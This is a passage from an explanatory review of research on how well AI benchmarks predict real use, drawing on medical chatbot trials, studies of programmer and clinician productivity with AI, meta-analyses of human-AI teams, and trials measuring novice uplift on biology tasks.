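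To see whether the simulation at least identified the difficult scenarios, the researchers fitted a straight line that predicts real participants' average score on a scenario from the simulated patients' score. With a slope of 1, a scenario on which simulated patients did 10 points better would be one on which real people also did 10 points better. With a slope of 0, the simulation carries no information. The slopes were:

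| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of care | 0.33 ± 0.25 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | 0.20 ± 0.38 |
| Relevant conditions | −0.01 ± 0.34 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The slopes for the level of care are a little hard to interpret because in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the ten simulated patients all chose correctly or all chose wrongly. Scores that jump between 0% and 100% flatten the line, so even a simulation that ranked the scenarios perfectly would have had a slope well below 1. The slopes for naming conditions don't have this problem, and their best estimate is that the simulation was uninformative. The margins of error are wide, however, because each line is based on only ten scenarios.

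In ChatBench, their study of multiple-choice questions, Chang and colleagues found a similar weakness in simulated users. They instructed GPT-4o to play a user with a question to answer. Across questions, the simulated users' accuracy had a correlation of about 0.4 with that of real users. The accuracy of the model alone correlated more strongly with real users' accuracy, at 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.61 for Llama-3.1-8b. The simulation greatly overestimated people's accuracy, mainly because the simulated users did not make human mistakes. After Chang and colleagues trained the simulator on real conversations about 60% of the questions, its correlation on the remaining questions rose to 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Llama. The trained simulator was therefore a clearly better predictor than the accuracy of the model alone for GPT-4o, but only slightly better for Llama, and it required the data from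 real users that simulation is meant to make unnecessary.

### How much each step contributed

Knowing that the whole fall was about 61 points does not tell a developer what to fix. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, therefore reanalysed Bean's data. They treat a benchmark as a set of assumptions about use and ask what each one costs when it turns out to be false. If R_B is a model's performance on the benchmark and R_D its performance in use, then

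R_D − R_B = Σ Γ_a,

where Γ_a is the contribution of assumption *a*. They relaxed three assumptions in turn:

| Assumption relaxed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors write the query | 95% | 83% | 12 points |
| The model answers in a single turn | 83% | 64% | 19 points |
| The model makes the final decision | 64% | 34% | 30 points |

Raman and colleagues call the first two *task assumptions*, because a researcher can test them with conversations alone, by comparing what real users write with the benchmark. Testing the third, an *outcome assumption*, requires data on what happens after the conversation. With the imaginary tax-help service, a researcher could learn from chat logs whether first-time filers mention a house move, but not what they then enter on the form. No benchmark made up of conversations can provide that information, however realistic the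 conversations are. In this case, such a benchmark would have predicted 64% when the true figure was 34%.

Surprisingly, repeated turns reduced performance more than the patients' wording did, even though a conversation lets the model ask for missing information. Some chatbots dropped a correct first answer later in the conversation, which fits this result, but Bean and colleagues found only two such cases in 30 transcripts.

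The size of each contribution depends on the order of the steps. Suppose, for illustration, that doctors' queries would have kept accuracy at 90% over several turns. Relaxing the second assumption first would then lower accuracy by only 5 points, and the patients' wording would lower it by another 26. The total drop would still be 31 points, as Raman and colleagues point out, because both orders start at 95% and end at 64%.

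That total holds only if the user's decision is counted last. The rate of correct answers fell from 64% before the decision to 34% after it, so users kept about 53% of the correct suggestions. If they had kept the same share when the model had full information, their decisions alone would have cut accuracy from 95% to about 50%. The decision would then account for 45 points of the gap and the conversation for only 16. The same figures give a different split in each order because one loss multiplies the other, which is another interaction effect.

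The right order depends on the purpose. The user's decision should come last when judging how well a more realistic benchmark could predict use, because it is the part the benchmark cannot measure. Someone who wants to improve the chatbot needs both calculations. Perfect conversations with no change in how people decide would raise accuracy from 34% to about 50%, roughly the level of the control group. Perfect decisions after the existing conversations would raise it to 64%.

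The 30 points attributed to the third step are also only what the first two leave unexplained, because Raman and colleagues did not measure how many participants rejected a correct suggestion. Those points therefore include participants who forgot a suggestion, misunderstood it or put little effort into a task that paid £2.25. The split also depends on how conversations are counted. Bean's own count found a relevant condition in 69% of them, not 64%, which means the first two steps together account for 26 points and the last for 35. Raman and colleagues present the analysis as an illustration based on a single trial, and the even split may not hold elsewhere.

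### Questions outside medicine

Researchers argued for testing people and models together before the current chatbots existed. In 2022 Lee, Srivastava and colleagues introduced HALIE, a framework for evaluating how people and language models interact on five kinds of task. According to Chang and colleagues, who built on this work, HALIE included an exploratory study in which people answered 30 MMLU questions with a model's help. For comparison, the HALIE team had the models answer alone, using a single letter, so part of any gap between the assisted and model-only results may come from the answer format rather than the people.

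ChatBench had many more questions and let the models answer freely, so it can show more precisely what people change. A benchmark assumes that the user enters the question more or less word for word, the model answers and the user accepts the answer. Only 34% of ChatBench conversations went like this. GPT-4o classified the conversations, so the figure is approximate.

Chang and colleagues looked at conversations that ended in a wrong answer even though the model, tested alone, had answered correctly in all 50 attempts. In 36% of the more than 300 such conversations with GPT-4o, the model gave the correct answer and the user chose another. It gave no clear answer in 43% and a wrong answer in 21%. Llama gave the correct answer in only 23% of 116 such conversations. Users had often asked a related but different question, for example by leaving out information that a mathematics problem needed.

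Most of these errors therefore arose from what people told the model. The split was more even in the medical trial, where about half of the wrong answers, by the simplified calculation above, followed a conversation that had mentioned a relevant condition. The tasks may explain the difference. ChatBench users only had to match the model's answer to one of four options, but the medical participants had to choose from a loose list of diagnoses, most of them wrong.

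People also corrected the models. Chang and colleagues examined conversations that ended with the right answer to questions the model almost always got wrong alone. In nearly half, the user's way of asking had led the model to the correct answer. In the rest, the user answered correctly although the model did not. These corrections helped Llama, the weaker model, more than GPT-4o. People using Llama were more accurate than Llama alone on 44% of questions and less accurate on 39%. For GPT-4o the figures were 15% and 57%. GPT-4o's lead shrank so much because a strong model has more correct answers to lose in conversation and fewer mistakes for a user to catch.

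Unlike the participants in Bean's medical study, the ChatBench workers clearly benefited from the AI. When they tried a question first and then consulted the model, they corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed only 10% of their right ones to wrong ones. But ChatBench compared the AI with no help, whereas Bean's control group had search engines and the health service's website.

### Newer models and chatbots that ask questions

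Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the three models they tested are now old. CNA reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, citing the company's internal data, said current models are significantly better at answering health questions. Bean and colleagues also expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but doubt whether real users will benefit.

Better medical knowledge could not have helped much with naming conditions, because the old models already did this correctly 95% of the time when given the full scenario. A newer model would have to get more information from people and present its conclusions in a way they can use. The old models had more room to improve at recommending the right level of care, and a test of a current product suggests that some of that room remains. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*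 examined the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers varied 60 scenarios written by clinicians to obtain 960 responses. The service recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but in 52% of all emergencies it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It advised some patients with impending respiratory failure to see someone within 24 to 48 hours.

No lay users took part in that test, but a worried person could easily mention that friends or relatives had played down the symptoms. When the text included such a remark, the advice in borderline cases was much more likely to change (odds ratio 11.7, with a wide interval from 3.7 to 36.6), usually towards less urgent care.

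A chatbot can reduce the first loss by interviewing the user. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, tested this in Google's Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026, with 13,917 people who described their own symptoms. They randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of a chatbot. The first, like an ordinary chatbot, left users to volunteer information. Two others worked through the standard questions of a medical history, such as when the symptoms began and what made them worse. The last two chose their own questions, using a variant of Wayfinding AI, which *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) describes as designed to draw out context that users may not think to mention.

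All four interviewing versions were more accurate than the ordinary one, by about 28% on average. A diagnosis counted as correct if the chatbot's five best suggestions included what a health professional had told the participant. Accuracy was 77.5% for the versions that asked standard questions and 72.1% for those that chose their own, a difference that could be due to chance. Asking for more information evidently mattered more than which questions the chatbot asked. The base version ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was no longer a leading model by the end of the study, so the gain came from changing the instructions rather than from a stronger model.

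This is good evidence that the first loss is avoidable, with some reservations. Only 1,228 participants reported a diagnosis, and some had lived with a chronic illness for years and knew what to say about it. About a third of the 40,000 people who enrolled completed a conversation, and they may have been unusually patient with questions. Above all, Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what people concluded from it. Participants in Bean's trial did not use about half of the correct suggestions, and an interview would not necessarily change that.

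Users who can judge a model's suggestions may miss fewer of the correct ones. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those who used a model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. The students' training may explain this difference, but so may the difficulty of the cases. In one case, nobody in the control group found the diagnosis, which left far more room for improvement than a common cold would.

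None of these studies measures whether lay people make better decisions with a 2026 model than without one. A trial in China comes closer, although its models date from 2025 at the latest. According to a registry entry reproduced by Syfrah (2025), the trial was designed for 6,360 adults, who each judged one of 48 scenarios unaided, then consulted a search engine or one of two DeepSeek models, V3 and R1, and answered again. The researchers also tested 33 physicians and the models alone on the same scenarios, so the results should show how much people improved with a model and how far they fell short of the model alone. The trial ended in July 2025, but the entry, last updated that November, contains no results.

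## Skilled workers and organisations using language models

Skilled workers can often spot mistakes that the lay people in Bean's medical trial would have missed. But checking and repairing a model's work takes time, and experts may need little help. Both may help explain why AI tools slowed down the experienced programmers in METR's early-2025 trial. METR's later data suggest a speed-up, although METR (2026) considers them too unreliable to show how large it is.

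### A trial with experienced programmers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, the programmers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether to allow AI on each task. They allowed it on 136 tasks and not on the other 110. Tasks took two hours on average. When AI was allowed, programmers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

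The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but their tasks took 19% longer with it (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, forecasting average savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The programmers were reasonably good at estimating in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they misjudged the effect of the AI, and a survey of their opinions would have indicated even the wrong direction for that effect.

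Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations with the help of screen recordings, interviews and comparisons between groups of tasks. With so few programmers, they treat the answers as suggestive only. They found support for five:

- The programmers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it did not help.
- They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.
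- The projects were large and complex, and programmers reported that AI did worse in such code.
- The AI was unreliable. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they made major changes to its code.
- Much of what a contributor needs to know about a project is unwritten, and the AI did not use it.

The evidence was against six other explanations that would have cast doubt on the trial itself. Most programmers used much the same kind of editor with and without AI, and they were still 24% slower with AI. Cheating was rare, and programmers used AI on most tasks where it was allowed. Abandoned tasks do not explain the slowdown, and other ways of measuring time or calculating the effect gave similar results. The models were among the best available at the time.

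The evidence on the remaining ten was mixed or unclear. Some programmers said the trial had led them to overuse AI, but they slowed down about as much as the others. Programmers wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work with AI, so their tasks may have grown, but those who noticed such growth slowed down less. Waiting for the AI took only 4% of their time. They showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. Better prompts or more computing time might have made the AI more reliable. Becker and colleagues could not rule out effects from the choice of tasks, the order in which programmers did them, the quality of first drafts or a possible reluctance among heavy AI users to take part. Some programmers found working with AI less tiring and may have accepted a delay in exchange.

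### Choosing which tasks to give a model

The programmers could choose not to use the AI, so having the option should hardly have slowed down anyone who cared only about speed and knew when it would help. Some of them must have misjudged when it would help or preferred working with it because it was easier.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, study how such misjudgements affect a model's performance in use. A benchmark fixes the mix of questions in advance. In use, people decide what to ask, and they do so partly on the basis of what they have seen the model do. The accuracy they get from a model *f* is

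Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)),

summed over all questions *x*. Here t is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not, and h(x | f) is the share of the person's questions that are question *x*. A benchmark replaces h with fixed shares that are the same for every model. With fixed shares, a model that answers everything a rival can answer, and more, never scores lower. With shares that depend on the model, it can.

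In their example, a weak model can do only arithmetic. A stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. After trying both, a user correctly concludes that the weak model is only good for arithmetic, but wrongly concludes that the strong one is good at all mathematics. If there are 100 questions of each kind, the user gives the weak model only the arithmetic questions, and it answers all 100 correctly. The user gives the strong model all 300 questions, and it answers 200 correctly, so its accuracy in use is 67%, compared with 100% for the weak model.

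The user may still prefer the strong model, which has answered twice as many questions. It is the worse choice only if the user loses more from a wrong answer than they gain from a right one. Suppose a right answer saves ten minutes and an unnoticed error wastes an hour. The weak model then saves 1,000 minutes, while the strong one saves 2,000 and wastes 6,000.

To find out how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues asked survey participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its response to a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 judgements across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their minds. According to MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), participants were much better at predicting what another person would get right than what a model would. People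 who can do hard problems can usually do related easy ones, but this is less true of models.

Vafa and colleagues then used a statistical model of these judgements to compare language models of different sizes. When mistakes had minor consequences, larger models did better on the questions people would choose to give them. When mistakes had serious consequences, the largest ones, including GPT-4, did worse, because a few good answers made people overconfident. The participants saw one answer at a time and did not delegate real work, so the effect could be much larger or smaller for someone who uses a model every day. Experience does not guarantee good judgement, though. The programmers in METR's trial typically had tens to hundreds of hours of practice with language models.

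### When a person and an AI beat the better of the two

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* summarises this meta-analysis. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The meta-analysis uses Hedges' g to put accuracy, error rates and quality ratings on one scale. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual scores, with a correction for small samples.

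On the outcomes these experiments measured, people with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. But people with AI did worse on average than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The average hides a large difference: g was 0.46 when people alone were better than the AI and −0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a study that used the same interface and the same level of AI accuracy for two tasks:

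| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The AI alone scored 73% in both cases, so nobody could have predicted from that score whether the combination would reach 69% or 90%. The people's unaided scores would have helped with that prediction. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the AI. The human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they reviewed, so this ability could greatly affect the combined result.

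Combinations of people and AI did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose between given options (g = −0.27), and slightly better when it was to create something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19). The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but the 34 results on creation were too few to rule out a true gain of zero.

Most of these experiments used older, non-generative AI. The same researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). They found a similar pattern across 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so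 the exact values may contain errors. The second figure also comes from only 171 results, because most experiments didn't measure the AI alone.

Both gains were larger when people and AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the earlier finding that people often make poor use of an AI's advice on decisions the AI could make better alone. Dividing the work may not have caused the larger gains, however, because tasks that are easy to divide may differ in other ways. An organisation also cannot always give a task to whichever of the person or the AI does it better alone. A clinic may not be allowed to let software treat patients alone, so it needs to know whether its staff do better with the software than without it.

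### Clinicians with a second opinion

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. The 21 participants were community health workers with three years of training, who often treat patients when no doctor is available. For each of 660 patient visits, a health worker wrote a care plan, received comments on it from a language model and revised it. A physician then independently examined and treated the patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had asked for them.

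The health workers said the assistance had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. The physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the model's comments lowered that figure by only about one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. Slightly fewer plans left out a needed drug or instruction, but the number of tests the physicians considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

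The laboratory results give a more objective measure. The table shows the share of patients for whom a plan included a test that proved unnecessary, because the result was negative or the patient had no relevant symptoms, and the share who had the condition but whose plan did not include the test:

| | Unnecessary test: before advice | After advice | Missed case: before advice | After advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
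| Malaria | 52.2% | 48.3% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Urinary tract infection | 7.1% | 10.7% | 3.7% | 3.4% |
| Anaemia | 8.2% | 13.4% | 10.0% | 9.8% |

Using the model led to fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for the other two conditions. It did not clearly help to find more of the people who were ill, since none of the changes in missed cases was statistically significant.

The model's advice was part of the problem. Its 3.75 recommendations per patient were about as likely to move tests and prescriptions away from the physician's choices as towards them. The health workers followed roughly a third of the recommendations, but were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. The model's advice was poor partly because it lacked information. It improved when the researchers gave the model the symptoms the physician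 had recorded, but only enough to close a small part of the gap between health workers and physicians.

How well the assistance appears to work also depends on who judges it. Academic physicians who had only read the notes for 59 patients found errors in a smaller share of the assisted plans, by 16 percentage points. Physicians who had met the patients found no significant improvement. Much of the disagreement concerned patients with high blood pressure, for whom the model recommended more treatment. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the treating physicians may have known better what these patients would actually do. Either way, a study based only on written notes would have been far more favourable to the model.

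A larger trial in Kenya measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without a language model built into the patient record. Reviewers rated the notes written with the model clearly higher. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the AI, but the interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1, which means no effect. Because treatment rarely failed in either group, a modest benefit would have been hard to detect even with more than 9,000 patients.

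In Kenya, clinicians' failure to fully follow good advice was a more common problem than bad advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious alert, and considered the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92%. The clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of cases and partly in another 57%, and the panel considered their response unjustified in 72%. Clinicians can also rely on a model too much. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who answered questions about skin conditions without being warned that some of the model's answers were wrong. As the title indicates, their accuracy improved, but they also relied on the model when they should not have.

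### From faster tasks to finished work

Even when AI makes a task faster, the organisation may gain much less. Suppose a job takes ten hours, of which three go on writing code and seven on deciding what to build, testing it and getting approval. If AI makes the writing three times faster, those three hours become one and the job takes eight. It is 10/8, or 1.25, times faster. In general, if a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes

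1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. With p = 0.3, even an AI that wrote code instantly would make the job only 1/0.7, or 1.43, times faster. And if reviewing the AI's code takes an extra hour, the gain in the original example shrinks from 1.25 to 1.11.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company whose chief technology officer asked in June 2025 for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before merging it. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so its results are probably better than average. The average active developer made 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

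AI probably did not cause all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues in the same months, and their main estimate is a gain of 46% at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted put the average gain since adoption at 14% and 18%, and neither was statistically significant at the 5% level. These methods may underestimate a benefit that grows with practice. The typical pull request almost doubled in length, so the developers did not simply split their work into smaller pieces. Adoption raised output by 44% in newer projects and by 12% in older ones, though the 12% estimate is uncertain. This pattern is consistent with METR's finding that large, mature projects are difficult for AI.

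The extra code moved the bottleneck to review. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by automating reviews. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewed 84% by the end, up from about 19%. Developers did not have to undo merged changes more often, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but this measure would miss code that works now and is hard to maintain later. Elsewhere, AI has added to the work of each review. Zhong and colleagues, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than code written by people.

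A pull request is only an intermediate product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) used data on more than 100,000 developers to measure how much of the increase reaches users. Code-completion tools raised commits (individual saved changes to a program) by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%. According to MIT Sloan, projects increased by only 50% and releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total use.

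The simple formula can reproduce these numbers. If writing code became 2.8 times faster and everything else stayed the same, releases would rise by 30% if writing had taken about 36% of the time behind each one. Demirer and colleagues instead estimate the *elasticity of substitution* between AI and human effort, which measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other. A value of 0 means that the two are useful only in fixed proportions. Their estimate of 0.25 is close to that. In the standard formula that economists use for this, it means that output is

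Y = (w·A⁻³ + (1 − w)·H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A and H are AI and human effort relative to their starting levels and w is the weight of the AI's part. With equal weights, raising A to 2.8 while H stays at 1 raises output by 24%. Raising A without limit would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption for illustration, but with any weights, further improvements in the AI's part soon add very little unless the human part grows as well.

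This is why the company's doubled pull requests do not conflict with the 30% rise in releases. He and colleagues measured pull requests, a stage close to the AI's own work, and the company had eased the next constraint, code review, by letting AI do much of it. The study did not measure how useful the added code was to customers.

### Agents that do whole jobs

If an agent does a job from start to finish, nobody can misunderstand its answers or ignore its advice, so testing the agent alone should better predict its performance in use. Under the bottleneck formula, doubling AI's speed from three to six times that of a person makes the whole job only 7% faster if AI does 30% of it, but 60% faster if AI does 90%. When agents do most of a job, a difference between them in a test therefore becomes a large difference in use.

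Vaccaro's results also support this argument for decisions that AI makes better than people. In the hotel-review task, leaving the person out would have raised accuracy from 69% to 73%, the AI's score when tested alone. The company that He and colleagues studied may be moving towards leaving people out. By the end of the study, it attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, and roughly a third of all pull requests had no human review. Testing the coding agent together with the AI reviewer may predict how those turn out better than a trial with programmers would. However, the label shows only that AI wrote the code, and a developer may still have chosen the task and corrected the agent along the way.

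The test also has to include everything the job requires. Becker and colleagues found preliminary evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a solution for some of the projects in METR's trial, but typically left out documentation, important tests or the project's rules on style. A benchmark that only checked whether the code worked would have passed changes that the project would not have accepted. Current agents are much better, but any automatic check that is narrower than the job can still overestimate them.

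The argument applies best to routine jobs with clear instructions, such as converting a large set of files from one format to another, where the agent can find all the information it needs and software can check the result. It applies to less of a clinic's work, because someone has to examine the patient before an agent can reason about the symptoms, and the patient has to follow the treatment. Someone also has to decide which jobs to delegate, and can be as wrong about an agent as Vafa's participants were about a model. Testing a coding agent also can't show whether people will use the software it writes, because that depends on what they need and how many similar apps they already have.

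## Whether a capable model makes a person more dangerous

A chatbot that can give the right answer may still fail to help a patient who describes the symptoms badly, and it may also fail to help someone who wants to cause harm. So a high score on a biology test does not show whether releasing a model makes an attack more likely. That depends on the model's uplift, which is how much more a person can do with it than with what they could already use, such as a search engine, a textbook or an older model.

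Suppose that a harmful project has two parts, working out what to do and carrying it out, and that the model helps only with the first. With invented numbers, the chances of success might be:

| | Works out what to do | Carries it out | Succeeds at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice without the model | 10% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Novice with the model | 60% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Trained person without the model | 70% | 40% | 28% |
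| Trained person with the model | 85% | 40% | 34% |

The novice becomes six times as likely to succeed, but the increase is only one percentage point. The trained person's chance rises by about a fifth, or 6 percentage points. Which increase matters more depends on how many novices and how many trained people would try. The example may underestimate how much a model helps with practical work, since it can suggest why an experiment failed.

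### Is safety a property of the model?

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, whether a model is safe depends on the context of its use. For example, a phishing email may only mention a deadline and ask the recipient to open an attachment. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never receives, so a developer could only prevent such emails by making the model refuse to write emails at all. Similarly, most of what a would-be bioterrorist would ask is ordinary biology. In their view, the hard parts of an attack are obtaining materials, working in a laboratory and spreading the result.

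They would therefore put most defences where attackers use a model's output, for example in the scanners that check incoming email. They would also judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that from existing models and other technology. They make an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as child sexual abuse material.

The argument is strongest for single requests. A company that hosts a model can examine everything an account has asked, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a much easier way to identify misuse. But even a long record may not reveal someone's intent. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts in 30 days of activity. The people in its published case studies were working scientists, and Anthropic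 could not be certain whether they meant harm. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that it blocked the activity anyway.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, so a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. Developers also have to decide on safeguards before release, when they do not yet know who will use the model or for what. Even if safety depends on context, they need to estimate uplift for the users they can foresee.

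### A trial in a physical laboratory

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of mid-2025. The developers' safety classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests, were switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus. They had safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but nobody taught them the laboratory work. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

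Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence of three tasks. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without.

Hong and colleagues then combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at about 86%. This analysis is weaker evidence than the comparison they had planned, because they added it after few people completed the tasks.

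The participants' behaviour suggests why the benefit was modest. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows a manual technique better than text does. The models often gave wrong answers in the task that depended most on detailed analysis, and novices would have struggled to notice the errors. People who used the models more did not do better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, and those without became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

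A determined attacker might get more out of the models than these volunteers, 40% of whom never uploaded an image for the model to examine. But Hong and colleagues supplied an equipped laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain. They also split the work into separate tasks, so the trial did not test whether anyone could manage a complete project.

### What a trial of this size can detect

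The number of people a trial needs in each group is roughly

n ≈ 16p(1 − p) / d²,

where p is the average success rate of the two groups and d is the difference between them. The 16 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², which is about 15.7. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d.

If models double the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the average rate p is 0.099 and the difference d is 0.066, so each group needs about 330 people. With 76 or 77 people per group, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a change only if the success rate rose to about 23%, three and a half times its starting level. Hong and colleagues tested only for an improvement, which lowers the number needed per group from 330 to about 250, still more than three times what they had. They estimated that their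 trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, for which the formula requires only about 70 people per group. The tasks were harder than experts and a pilot had suggested. As a result, the observed ratio of the success rate with models to the rate without them, 0.79, has a wide interval, from 0.24 to 2.62. The models might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times what it was without them, so the null result does not show that they are safe.

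The rarer success is, the more people a trial needs. When p₀, the success rate without the model, is small, detecting a doubling takes about 24/p₀ people per group. If one unaided person in a thousand would succeed, each group needs about 24,000 people. Researchers who study rare outcomes therefore have to measure partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. Partial progress matters for safety if people who get further would eventually finish, and an eight-week trial cannot establish whether they would.

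### Computer-based tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on biology problems that people solve at a computer. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between using models and working with the internet alone. Another 47 people, who had scientific training and programming experience, typically did one longer task each, either with models or with the internet alone. Across eight sets of tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87).

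The novices with models outscored experts without them on three of the four question sets for which Zhang and colleagues had expert results. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them, as in Bean's medical trial.

The difference from the laboratory trial is more likely due to the tasks than to newer models, because both studies used models from about the same time, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. A model can produce the complete answer to a computer-based question, so the novice only has to recognise and enter it. In a laboratory, the person still has to carry out the instructions by hand, notice when something goes wrong and describe it to the model.

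The success rate without a model also limits how large the ratio can be. More than 55% of Hong's control group succeeded at growing cells, so even a model that made everyone succeed would have raised the rate by a factor of only 1.8. The ratio can be much larger on difficult exam questions, because an untrained person rarely gets them right.

The size and make-up of the groups also call for caution. Ten people supplied the written and multiple-choice answers, and some participants had experience in testing language models, which may have made them better than average at using the models. The fourfold figure is good evidence that models can supply knowledge that novices lack. But using it as the uplift for a whole project would greatly overestimate the danger, because most of the project takes place away from a computer.

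### Persuasion

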